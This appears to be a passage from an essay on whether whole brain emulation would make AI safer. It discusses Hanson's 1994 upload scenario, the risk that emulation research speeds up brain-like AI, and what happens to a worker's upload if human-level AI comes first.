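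Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg considered this danger and concluded that emulation research may not help AI developers very much, because it doesn't necessarily depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. Hanson similarly compares emulation to moving a program to a new computer without knowing how it works. But a method that can copy the whole cortex can also copy part of it, and AI developers could experiment on that part without understanding it either. Salamon says that all three main inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. She is particularly uncertain whether anyone could make emulation come first.

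Some of the research is probably less dangerous than the rest. Neuroscientists have already studied small pieces of cortex in detail, so a whole-brain map might add little to what AI developers know about how cortex learns. It could reveal more about the small groups of cells that produce drives such as hunger and loneliness, which might help people design AI with humane motives. Recording Joan's memories seems safer still, because AI developers would learn almost nothing from them about how to build a better learning system. Turning a generic human model into a copy of Joan may therefore add less danger than building the generic model.

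Another reply is that AI is already advancing quickly without copying brains, so emulation research can't make much difference. If so, emulations will probably also arrive too late to make AI safer. This reply may reassure people who want emulation for survival or science, but it weakens the case for emulation as a way to make AI safer.

Hanson also favored hurrying because computers would keep improving during any delay, so the first uploads would run faster and copy themselves more cheaply when they appeared. The change would then be more sudden, and people who uploaded later would find it harder to compete. This argument holds only if uploads will eventually dominate the economy.

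### If AI comes first

Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that people learn to copy brains before they can design human-level AI. He based this on his impression from nine years of AI research, and acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. In late 2026 the assumption looks doubtful. Asimov Press says that researchers could now map a mouse's brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 report put the cost of proofreading alone at $7 billion or more. But it still expects the first human emulation to take decades, while language models can already finish a sentence as a person would without copying anyone's brain. The essay's author once hoped emulation would make AI safer, but is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. If emulation takes 30 years and human-level AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that emulation comes first is only about 21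 per cent. If AI comes first, the motive for copying workers largely disappears, because Hanson's investors pay for scans expecting the uploads to earn wages. He suggested in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer. If a program can draft contracts as well as Joan before anyone can scan her, her employer has no reason to pay for the scan.

AI could also make emulation easier. Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AI system might produce emulations, which could then help develop more advanced AI safely. AI already helps researchers trace neurons and correct the results. If it eventually did most of the work of building Joan's upload, the cost might fall enough for her family to pay for it themselves.

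Joan's upload would then enter an economy that had little use for its labour, and firms would have no reason to edit it into a better worker. The contributor who made the short-stage argument allowed for this, predicting an economy of neuromorphic systems only if other kinds of AI didn't become dominant first. The upload might still choose to change, and it would need some way to pay for computing. But with less pressure to compete for work, it could stay similar to Joan for much longer than the short-stage argument implies.
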